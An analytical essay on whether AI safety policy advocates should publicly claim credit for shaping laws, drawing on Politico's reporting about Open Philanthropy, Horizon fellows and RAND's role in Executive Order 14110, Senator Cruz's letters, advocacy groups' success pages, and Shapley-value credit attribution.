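# Claiming public credit for influence on AI policy: the case for restraint and the objections

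## The norm and the Politico reports behind it

AI safety policy is the effort to get governments to guard against serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In Washington, much of it is insider work, meaning private advice to officials rather than press, petitions and public campaigns. Some of the people involved hold to an informal norm that advocates should not boast in public about having shaped a law or a government decision. The norm applies to the staff of advocacy groups and think tanks, the foundations that fund them, and anyone who writes up their successes in forum posts, grant reports or job advertisements.

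The norm discourages credit claims, which are public statements that a person or group caused, or helped to cause, a policy outcome. It permits full disclosure, which means publicly stating who funds, employs or advises whom and what they are asking for, without any claim about results.

Defenders of the norm tend to point to a run of Politico articles from late 2023 and the first half of 2024. Brendan Bordelon, who covers the tech industry's lobbying, wrote most of them, beginning in October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The defenders suppose that advocates talked too freely about their own influence and so gave a reporter his story. This claim can be checked against the articles themselves.

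### The network that Politico described

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. It began at Oxford University, and early on it favoured projects such as distributing mosquito nets to prevent malaria. Many of its members later came to think that advanced AI might kill everyone, and the movement is now a large source of money and staff for AI safety work.

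Much of the money comes from Open Philanthropy, the foundation at the centre of the Politico reports, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In the announcement of the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had helped the couple give over $4 billion, and it listed its achievements. On housing, it wrote that its grantees had "led the charge" on specific measures in New York and California. On AI, it claimed to have "jumpstarted the field" of safety and security from 2015 onwards, but mentioned no law or government order. That may be restraint, or it may have had fewer clear successes to list on AI.

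The Horizon Institute for Public Service was founded in 2022. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023), it trains people with technical expertise for policy work and helps them find one- or two-year placements, aiming to build a pipeline of tech-savvy public servants. Horizon pays its fellows' salaries while they work in government offices or think tanks, an arrangement that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 permits. The programme began as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. Open Philanthropy's public grant page recorded $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort and listed the fellows with their host organisations.

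Open Philanthropy also pays for research at think tanks. According to Bordelon's October article, it gave the RAND Corporation $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) received several smaller grants. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND.

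Critics objected not only to Open Philanthropy's influence but also to its ties to AI companies, which they saw as a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake into his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). By then the stake was reportedly worth about $500 million.

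### The articles and the replies to them

Bordelon's main claim in October 2023 was that Open Philanthropy, acting through Horizon, was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He wrote that the wider network was pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term dangers, and that critics feared this would draw attention away from present harms such as bias and might benefit the leading companies. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three chief lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

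Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. He said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation, which even then "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". He denied that anyone was acting for financial gain, and argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies more than start-ups. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, said that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Both men pointed out that other organisations, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement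 of Science, also fund congressional fellows. Bordelon made a similar point in early December, in an article on congressional AI staffers funded by tech giants such as Google and Microsoft.

The think tanks defended their independence. RAND and CSET said donors had no say over their findings, and CNAS said it took no institutional positions. The host offices' replies are more relevant to how much the fellows had achieved. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said the fellow there had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Offices have reasons to present the senator as the author of his policies, so these answers are weak evidence.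 Still, the article does not trace any clause of a bill to a fellow.

In mid-December, Bordelon reported that RAND had played key roles in President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Senator Ted Cruz later summarised the article in a letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee published. In Cruz's account, Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, while a RAND spokesperson mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions.

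On 30 December Politico published the feature that people remember for the phrase "AI warriors" in its headline, which also circulated as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. It widened the subject from fellows to a whole culture. Bordelon wrote that a "small army" of effective altruists had descended on Washington and was dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. One anonymous biosecurity researcher called it "an epic infiltration". Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that it was a mistake to read his group's focus on catastrophic risks as "a dismissal of all other research". He argued that data on catastrophes that have not yet happened are bound to be thin, and that people had called the group's work on pandemics speculative until COVID arrived. He accepted that experts disagree about AI and asked people to weigh the arguments.

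The feature also contains a fair amount of evidence against its own thesis. Representative Ted Lieu was noncommittal when pressed at a film screening to restrict open-source AI. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, had heard that the newcomers "were having trouble getting through" because they asked for huge things.

Bordelon's February 2024 article, *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had registered their first lobbyists. Until then, he wrote, groups worried about extinction had mostly avoided public attention and worked through think tanks and fellowships. Critics called the lobbying a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. Nathan Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, replied that the risks remained neglected and that AI development could outpace attention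 to them.

By May 2024 Bordelon was reporting that the network was losing ground. A loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch also involved, was arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Key lawmakers had already softened their positions. Lieu, who a year earlier had said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems, now wanted to hear what the specific threat was before he would legislate. Jay Obernolte, chair of the House AI task force, called licensing "the wrong path" and said that his colleagues had become more realistic. This article appeared only seven months after the October headline about a network that "took over Washington", and anyone who treats that headline as a measure of influence has to account for the later reporting.

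### What the articles used as evidence

The October article relies mainly on routine disclosures. Bordelon took the sums from Open Philanthropy's grants and many of the placements from Horizon's website, including the biography that showed Blumenthal's fellow had come from OpenAI. He didn't need these pages to claim any success, because he could set donors, salaries and committee assignments side by side and let readers draw the inference. The network's openness did little for its reputation. Four days later Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, told readers of Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Bordelon had not used the word "covertly", though one of his interviewees called the arrangement "kind of hidden".

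Most of the interpretation in the reports comes from interviews with critics. For the October report, Politico interviewed four, all on the record: the AI researcher Deborah Raji, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former congressman and a director at a watchdog group. The December feature relies much more on interviews. Bordelon spoke to more than half a dozen sceptical researchers, several of whom asked for anonymity because EA-linked donors fund their organisations. Their fear is some evidence of the donors' power over the research field, but weak evidence about what changed in Congress.

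Private material plays a smaller part. Photographs showed two Horizon fellows inside a closed Senate forum. A RAND researcher emailed a licensing proposal, asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. He was claiming access but not results. The closest thing to a boast was also private. Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" the coming executive action, as the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported. A norm about public statements would not have covered his remark or the researcher's.

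The remaining source is what the groups had published about their own role, and it did less damage than the norm's defenders suppose. The October article quotes two documents about the fellowship. The first is a web page where, according to Bordelon, Open Philanthropy said that its fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation". He cited it to support the statement that Horizon fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills".

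The page is in effect a job advertisement. Open Philanthropy posted it to recruit the first cohort, with a deadline of 15 September 2021, before any fellow had started work and two years before the article. The phrase comes from a list of what congressional fellows do, along with researching policy topics, preparing for hearings and building coalitions. Many congressional aides could list the same duties. The list describes future work and claims no outcome, so it is not a credit claim by the definition above, and someone strictly following the norm could have published it unchanged. Defenders of the norm can fairly say that loose recruiting language ended up in the story, but a rule against boasting would not have kept it out.

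The second document, a Google file that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Bordelon contrasted the document with the denials of screening, and noted that the language about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's page.

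He could have found stronger wording in public. The 2021 post *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" first among three selection criteria. (Longtermism is the view that present decisions should give heavy weight to effects on the far future.) In a question-and-answer thread, *AMA the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the organisers wrote that they were "particularly excited" to support fellows who shared the foundation's long-term focus. They expected the programme otherwise to resemble TechCongress closely. Both posts predate Horizon, so they do not contradict what Zwetsloot said about its practice in 2023. They are harder to reconcile with Levine's account that the foundation stood back from screening, unless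 the consultants chose all the fellows in its name. The awkward passages describe a selection criterion and contain no boasts. The October article quotes neither post.

Neither the October article nor the December feature quotes a forum post, a grant report or a job advertisement as a boast. Where the feature credits effective altruists with success, the credit comes from Bordelon or from onlookers. Zach Graves, of the Foundation for American Innovation, called their work "not a bad early effort". His colleague Samuel Hammond, an ally of the movement, said it deserved a lot of credit for being ahead of the curve on AI. Boasts on forums may have first drawn a reporter's attention without reaching print, but neither article gives any sign of that.

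Later coverage fits the defenders' worry somewhat better. In a report on the fellowship written after August 2025, the Washington Examiner cited profiles that Horizon had published of its fellows. One profile credited a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with work "supporting export controls", a policy that many effective altruists favour, and the newspaper presented this as a sign of the institute's influence. Horizon answered that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that the host organisation directs each fellow's work. A group's own account of its people's work was used as evidence against it, which is close to what the norm is meant to prevent, though the profile said only that the fellow had contributed to the work and did not claim any effect on the result.

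The Washington Examiner needed nothing of the kind for an April 2026 report, which used freedom-of-information documents to show that Matheny, while in the White House, had brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help shape AI policy. Buchanan said that he had complied with all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The newspaper relied on another news outlet, Semafor, to establish his importance. Semafor had called him "one of the key architects" of the limits on chip exports to China.

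## How a statement of influence is used against its author

The best-documented case of a remark about influence harming the speaker's organisation concerns the RAND Corporation's part in Executive Order 14110. The case is awkward for defenders of the norm because the man who made the remark was talking to his own staff.

### From a staff meeting to a Senate letter

Matheny spoke to the internal meeting some days before Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The Washington Examiner quoted him as saying that RAND's analyses had "informed" both the order and new export controls. Heads of research organisations routinely tell their staff this sort of thing. "Informed" is also a modest word, since an analysis can inform a decision if somebody in government has read it.

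Bordelon's Politico article of mid-December made the remark public. It is unclear who passed the remark on, but there is no sign that RAND published it. The article also contained the much larger claim about "substantial" drafts. According to Senator Cruz's summary, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, the RAND staff who supplied the drafts included a senior information scientist and worked mainly on Section 4, which contains the reporting duties.

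The spokesperson's narrower account did RAND little good. An AI researcher told Politico that by "serving as the initial recommender for key provisions" RAND had stopped being a technical assistance operation and become an "influence operation", and the conservative website Liberty Nation repeated the line. The researcher seems to have drawn the worst conclusion from RAND's own cautious description. Retellings also enlarged RAND's role. Within a day, DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) described RAND as "drafting the final documents", next to a quotation in which RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said only that RAND did research and shared it with policymakers.

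In a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024, Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped the White House draft the order. The letter, which is on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, cites only the Politico article for this claim. Cruz had turned a remark to staff into an open admission, and "informed" into help with drafting. Matheny may have said more at the meeting than the Washington Examiner quoted, but Cruz cited nothing further. Cruz then wrote that RAND's spokesperson had "tried to minimize" the work. A narrower statement looks like a cover-up once an earlier one has been treated as a confession, so RAND had no good way to correct the record.

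RAND's accounts are fairly consistent with each other. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* (2025), a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND's researchers had provided expertise "to inform the EO" when policymakers asked for it. Matheny had also used the verb "inform" two years earlier. These accounts conflict with Politico's report of substantial drafts, and only the drafts themselves could settle the matter.

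As further evidence, Cruz wrote that the order captured all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who directed a RAND centre, had given a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Alstott's testimony was a public statement of what he wanted the government to do, which the norm allows. The match is weak evidence of influence, because the hearing took place less than six weeks before the signing, and officials and outside experts could have been drawing on the same ideas.

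Cruz also said that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, and he wrongly called the foundation "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. The sum was easy to find, because Open Philanthropy had described a $5.5 million gift for a technology policy training programme and a research fund, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) recorded another $10.5 million. Cruz added that Matheny sat on Horizon's board and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust that oversees Anthropic.

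Cruz gave RAND two weeks to answer five demands, which the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) lists in full. RAND was to explain its role in drafting the order, and to identify the staff, fellows and consultants who had worked on it or advised the government about it. It was also to list its federal grants and contracts on AI and misinformation, list every meeting with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023, and hand over all the documents and research it had given the government since Biden took office. Cruz also invited people with knowledge of the matter to contact his office. He was the committee's senior minority member, so he could not compel a reply on his own. Such a request is still serious for an organisation that advises officials in private, because a list of meetings exposes the officials too.

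Without Matheny's remark, Cruz would have lost the phrase "openly admitted" but kept nearly everything else in the letter. Much of it concerns a separate accusation, that RAND had helped the administration censor social media. As evidence, Cruz cited contracts from 2021 and 2022 for misinformation research for the Department of Homeland Security. He was also writing less than eight weeks before a presidential election in which the Democratic candidate was Kamala Harris, whom he called the "AI Czar".

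### What Cruz took from a public report

Two months later, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit research organisation. In the letter, dated 21 November 2024 and also released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. That law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. Cruz cited GovAI's own published annual report as evidence that its staff had "personally lobbied policymakers in Washington, D.C."

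The closest passage in GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) says only that Ben Garfinkel, the director, and Markus Anderljung "met with policymakers in Washington, DC". The letter called this lobbying. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), added a subject and a wider set of targets, stating that GovAI had "lobbied federal lawmakers and bureaucrats about U.S. AI policies".

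The same annual report contains an actual claim of credit, which Cruz did not use. In a farewell to Lennart Heim, a researcher who was leaving for RAND, GovAI wrote that his work on the governance of computing power "has shaped AI policy in both the US and UK". That sentence would have been strong support for Cruz's case that there was foreign influence on American policy, but his staff may have missed it. Even if GovAI had cut every boast from the report, Cruz could still have cited the meetings, the comments to federal agencies and the appearance at a Senate forum.

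Boasting about influence carries a legal risk, though Cruz did not press it. The passage of the Act that he quoted defines political activity as anything a person "believes will, or that the person intends to" influence American policy. An organisation that publicly celebrates its influence makes that belief easier to prove. The Act exempts scholarly work, but Cruz read the exemption as covering only those who do nothing else, so a research group that advertises its effect on policy also weakens its best defence. The rest of his case was weaker. To show that GovAI was foreign, he relied on its British base and leadership, but its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, an American foundation.

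Critics can also quote a statement about influence years later. In 2017 Matheny told an audience of effective altruists that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" and that even "fairly junior positions" could "wield incredible influence". Fox News quoted the talk in 2025, along with an anonymous former Defense Department official who said Matheny had since carried out every one of his calls to "infiltrate" think tanks and government. RAND's spokesperson answered that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. Matheny was giving career advice and claimed no result, so the talk falls outside the norm as people usually state it. But the talk was public, and it helped critics more than the sentence about an analysis that had "informed" an order, because it gave them a motive and a plan in his own words.

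### The arguments for restraint

The earliest explicit advice in the movement's publications against claiming credit seems to date from April 2019, more than four years before the Politico series. *Tom Kalil on how to do the most good in government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is an interview with Kalil, who had worked on science and technology policy in the Clinton and Obama White Houses. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that produced it, listed "Why you can get more done by not taking credit" among the topics. The advice is about being effective in government generally and is not specific to AI or hostile reporters.

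Later that year, in *Managing risk in the EA policy space*, Hilton (2019) urged people with access to power to think carefully about reputational risks and the risks of promoting bad policy and spreading dangerous information. His summary has no rule about claiming credit. The norm against doing so is mostly informal, and several of the arguments for it have no clear author.

One argument for restraint concerns the official who adopts an outsider's proposal and has to defend it to superiors, Congress and the press as the government's own decision. If the outsider then claims credit, the official appears to have merely passed along someone else's idea and has a reason not to consult the outsider again. Officials tend to describe policy as originating inside government. In an interview in The Cipher Brief (2024), the White House adviser Ben Buchanan gave "a lot of credit" to Alondra Nelson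 and her team at the Office of Science and Technology Policy for an earlier non-binding paper on AI, and described the executive order as making much of that vision more concrete. Buchanan had come from CSET and was not a neutral witness on outside influence. Still, an organisation that hopes to advise him again would be unwise to contradict him in public. This argument would hold even if journalists took no interest, and it fits Kalil's advice better than the other arguments do.

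A second argument is that claiming credit for a result makes the claimant easier to attack, because opponents no longer have to trace the result to them. The RAND case partly supports this, but opponents can also attack when no one has claimed success. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money", which he said had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As Fortune (2025) reported, his evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, against 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll cannot show that Open Philanthropy caused the difference, so Sacks was assuming that its grants had that influence.

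Restraint might also keep a policy from becoming identified with one faction or party. A Republican who could support testing AI models on its merits may find it harder to support a measure known as the effective altruists' project, or as Biden's. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024) attacked the order through Paul Christiano, whom the government had just appointed head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. It introduced him as a leader of the effective altruist movement, which it said Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire, had made popular. Nobody could have kept the appointment quiet, because it was public business.

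Some people in the field have gone further and criticised the decision to seek an executive order at all, because only one party backed it. They argue that advocates should first have found Republicans willing to endorse the ideas. If they are right, the partisan label came from the use of an executive order, and advocates would have received it even if they had said nothing publicly about their work.

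In 2024 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made the broadest argument. He described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. His examples included raising large sums, seeking influence in governments and companies, and favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. He thought the community did this more than most advocacy groups, partly because it reasons from consequences, feels great urgency and concentrates on elites. He said this did not make its members selfish or their strategies wrong.

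Ngo then argued that the world defends itself against such behaviour. Outsiders cannot easily check anyone's motives, and good arguments are often excuses made up afterwards, so people look at who would gain power and resist accordingly. His examples included conspiratorial journalism and criticism of billionaire philanthropy. He expected these struggles to become harder as more people realised what control over AI was worth, and advised the community to put more effort into competence and legitimacy, the latter for example by informing the public.

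On this account, claiming credit is dangerous because it publicizes a gain in power. But Ngo was mainly concerned with the power itself, which silence does not reduce. He also warned that attempts to avoid bad publicity often do more harm than the publicity itself, and he included efforts to keep information from being released among his examples of power-seeking. He did not propose a rule about credit, and his argument is a stronger reason for people to change how they seek influence than to avoid gloating.

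### What reporters relied on in 2025 and 2026

If hostile coverage drew mainly on boasts, later reports should contain many of them. The Washington Examiner's reporting is a fair test because it covered the subject several times.

Its 2025 report on Horizon comes closest, because it drew on Horizon's own profiles of its fellows. Besides the House fellow already mentioned, the Washington Examiner cited a data scientist who had researched whether export controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks while he was at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. It also cited Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape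 the bill. The report's suggestion that the fellow did rests only on the placement and the unanswered question. Horizon came under suspicion even though, by the newspaper's count, it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

The Washington Examiner based its April 2026 report on Matheny and Buchanan on government records showing that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan while he worked at the White House and that the federal government reimbursed the university each month. The newspaper also cited CSET's funding from Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic. It conceded that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. A public claim of credit would have added little to a story based on personnel files.

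By May 2026 critics were making nearly the opposite complaint, that the movement was hiding its influence. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) examined Humans First, a group led by Amy Kremer, a long-standing Trump ally, that called for careful regulation of AI. The group had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. The newspaper cited a report by the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, which put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years and accused it of hiring Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". Some Trump allies wondered whether Humans First was a front for big donors. Kremer replied that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that Humans First was already separate when she joined. Never mentioning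 one's influence is a poor answer to the complaint that one is hiding it.

### Whether the remark cost the order anything

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) noted that this was one of the first things he did on returning to office. Matheny's remark, the Politico article, Cruz's letter and the revocation may not form a single causal chain, though it is easy to read them as one.

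The way Trump revoked the order counts against that reading. He cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in a single document, and most of them had nothing to do with AI or RAND. The Republican platform had already promised to repeal the AI order in July 2024, two months before Cruz wrote to Matheny. Cruz objected that the order would allow censorship, burden innovation and protect established companies, and those objections would have applied whoever had drafted it. RAND's own researchers had warned in an April 2024 paper that a new president could overturn the order, and had suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Cruz quoted that paper in the letter that the Senate Commerce Committee published.

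The remark therefore probably had almost no effect on whether the order survived. Stories about RAND and effective altruism may have helped make repeal more attractive to some Republicans, but it is hard to see what difference this made when the platform commitment was already in place and a new president was cancelling his predecessor's orders in bulk.

The later history of related policies also fits poorly with the idea that their association with effective altruism doomed them. The AI Safety Institute, whose appointment of Christiano had annoyed The Federalist, survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, according to Fortune (2026), which attributed the administration's growing interest in oversight to national security and Anthropic's Mythos model. That May, Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of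 implementing many Biden-era* (2026) reported that the president was considering an executive order of his own, after his advisers had spent more than a year attacking Biden's approach as too burdensome. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, played a key role in persuading him not to sign it. Trump later signed a scaled-down version, according to Gizmodo.

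## Why groups claim credit and how far the claims can be believed

Groups claim credit despite the political risk mainly because it helps them raise money. A foundation can't measure a grantee's influence on a senator as easily as it can count the meals a food bank serves, so it relies heavily on what the grantee and others report. In a 2011 Stanford Social Innovation Review article about American advocacy in general, the political scientist Steven Teles and the former foundation official Mark Schmitt wrote that all advocates have "profound incentives to overstate their own importance".

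The incentive to claim credit may be growing in AI policy. In *The Flood* (2026), Anton Leicht expects many employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich as their firms go public, and some of them to spend the money on politics. He notes that the biggest advocacy networks build up connections and track records that help them raise more money. Many of the new donors will probably know few people in Washington, so a list of victories on a group's website is one of the few pieces of evidence they can read for themselves.

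### What groups say they have done

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, keeps such a list. The larger of the two victories in its *Success Stories* (2025) is the defeat of a plan to ban state AI laws for ten years, which was part of a budget bill until the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1. ARI wrote that it "led the campaign to stop it", citing more than 25,000 signatures and a letter from 260 state lawmakers, among other details. It also wrote that the plan "likely would have passed without the work of ARI and other advocacy organizations". ARI was openly claiming to have helped change the outcome, though fairly carefully, since it wrote "likely" and shared the credit. It also named its funders, including Open Philanthropy, on the same page.

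Encode, another advocacy group, counts the same defeat among its "recent wins" and says it built and still runs the "historic coalition" against such bans. Both accounts may be true, because one group can build a coalition while another leads a campaign. But donors who read only Encode's page would get quite a different idea of who was in charge from donors who read only the other group's. The vote can't settle the matter, because although no single group's work decided a 99 to 1 result, some senators may have joined the winning side late, and the contest could have been close a few days earlier.

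ARI was less careful about the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against sexual deepfakes. It wrote that "our advocacy ensured" that the bill passed both chambers with strong support from both parties. ARI describes real effort, including a coalition of more than two dozen organisations and hundreds of calls from voters, but that doesn't show that the bill needed it. Encode says only that it "helped pass" the Act, which is easier to believe but gives donors less information.

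Claims of this kind also attract applicants. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) advertised three jobs in the spring of 2026 in *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*. It said that its contributions "have been incorporated into major documents", such as the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, and that it advised decision-makers "at the highest levels". If true, this is useful to someone choosing an employer, since few people want their work to be ignored.

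Policymakers seem to be a small part of the audience for public claims of credit. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), Charbel-Raphael Segerie reported that CeSIA, which he co-founded, studied its LinkedIn page and found that the vast majority of likes came from people already in the AI safety community. Only direct messages had reached policymakers. He still thought public channels were essential for building an organisation's profile and making strong hires. A group that stops claiming credit therefore loses standing with potential funders and staff, and it loses more if its rivals keep claiming credit. This makes the norm of restraint hard to sustain unless groups have another way to show their worth.

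### Five groups and one bill

Even an honest group can't easily work out its share of a result. Suppose five groups work for a bill that passes, and it would have failed if any one of them had stayed out. Each group's counterfactual effect is then the whole bill. All five can truthfully tell their donors that the bill would have failed without them, and the claims add up to 500%.

Now suppose that any three of the five groups would have been enough. If one group drops out, four remain and the bill still passes, so each group has a counterfactual effect of zero. The five effects add up to zero, although the bill would have failed if no group had taken part. If a funder concluded that each group was dispensable and stopped paying three of them, the bill would fail.

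Equal sharing gives each group 20% in both cases. In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere (2019) recommended a more general rule from cooperative game theory that gives the same answer here. A group's Shapley value is what it adds when it joins the campaign, averaged over every order in which the groups could join. The last group to join makes the difference when the bill needs all five, and the third does when it needs three. In both cases, each group is in the deciding position in a fifth of the orders.

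The rule also works when groups are not interchangeable. Suppose the bill needs one particular group, perhaps because the committee chair trusts nobody else, plus any two of the other four. The indispensable group gets 60% of the credit and the others get 10% each. Counterfactual effects would be 100% for the first group and zero for the rest, which seems unfair to the four, since at least two of them had to take part.

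Shapley values always add up to the total impact, so five groups can't each take full credit for the same bill. But calculating them requires knowing which combinations of groups would have succeeded, and nobody knows that in a real campaign. Each share also depends on how the participants are counted. In one of Sempere's hypothetical cases, a charity's reminders bring 500,000 more people to a government vaccination programme. If the government counts as one body, the charity's share is 250,000 people. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000. A bill has sponsors, committee staff and party leaders as well as outside advocates, so each of the five groups probably deserves less than 20% of the credit.

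Luck makes claims of credit even harder to judge. Teles and Schmitt compared the campaign for American health care reform, which succeeded in 2010, with the campaign for a cap on carbon emissions, which never got a vote in the full Senate. Both campaigns had years of preparation and a great deal of money, and Teles and Schmitt thought the difference in outcome might have been mainly "dumb luck". In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to a game of Russian roulette in which the advocates' target holds a gun with 20,000 chambers. Advocates have to load the bullet, but chance mostly decides when the gun goes off. He concluded that people almost always read too much into political success.

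### CeSIA and the reader who doubted it

Segerie's post defends insider work, and it became a small test of how people receive a public claim of credit. He published it on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, and then on the EA Forum on 1 July 2026. He estimated that 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible, consisting of private memos and letters that are each meant for a single policymaker. He described the centre's website as "a showcase of impact and projects to maximize credentials" and said it did not necessarily reflect the centre's daily work. The head of an advocacy group rarely says this about his own website. His description is a good reason to discount such websites generally, because CeSIA is unlikely to be the only group that picks what to display.

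The post opens with fourteen questions about who was behind events in AI policy, such as who convinced Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, of AI's risks, and who got rules for general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act. Segerie wrote that CeSIA had taken part in some of these events and that he did not really know the answer to many of the questions.

A reader who works closely with French policy circles objected that it was very hard to measure who had caused the outcomes, and that CeSIA's actions seemed unlikely to have done so. Segerie answered that he had framed the list as open questions and had conceded that outside pressure might have made the insiders' work possible. He accepted that a long list of major outcomes, followed by a remark about having been in some of the rooms, could exaggerate CeSIA's contribution. He added a note to the post saying that "CeSIA was not in the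 vast majority of those rooms."

He also said he firmly credited CeSIA only with outcomes that people could check, or soon would be able to. These were amendments to a G7 questionnaire for AI companies, a section of a UNESCO draft on how AI systems should not behave, a YouTube interview with the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and an opinion poll. The interview and the poll are easier to verify than the other two. Anyone can see that the questionnaire asks about whistleblower protection, for example, but readers can't tell from the published text who proposed the question.

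The reader was mostly satisfied about attribution but objected that nothing improves invisible work when it is bad, because nobody criticizes it, its failures aren't seen and the group's reputation doesn't suffer. Segerie had argued that perhaps three or four people matter in a country's executive branch. In that case, one clumsy group could lose access for everyone else, and the others might never learn why. The reader also worried that a trusted adviser has reasons to avoid raising anything unwelcome. The reader didn't ask for less insider work, but wanted insiders to be open about their reasoning.

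Segerie had already addressed part of this. When the reader first complained about groups playing politics without experience, Segerie replied that most of the post was about how to avoid doing so, and that CeSIA took advice from people with political experience. In the post he had warned that an adviser who never says what he believes risks becoming a sycophant, and that "reputation is everything" in such small circles. Reputation provides some correction, since an official who receives a poor memo can stop calling. But the group may not find out what it did wrong, and its funders may not find out at all. The post's own history supports the reader, because Segerie clarified his claim after making it where someone who knew the French scene could see it. The same list in a confidential grant report would probably have gone unchallenged.

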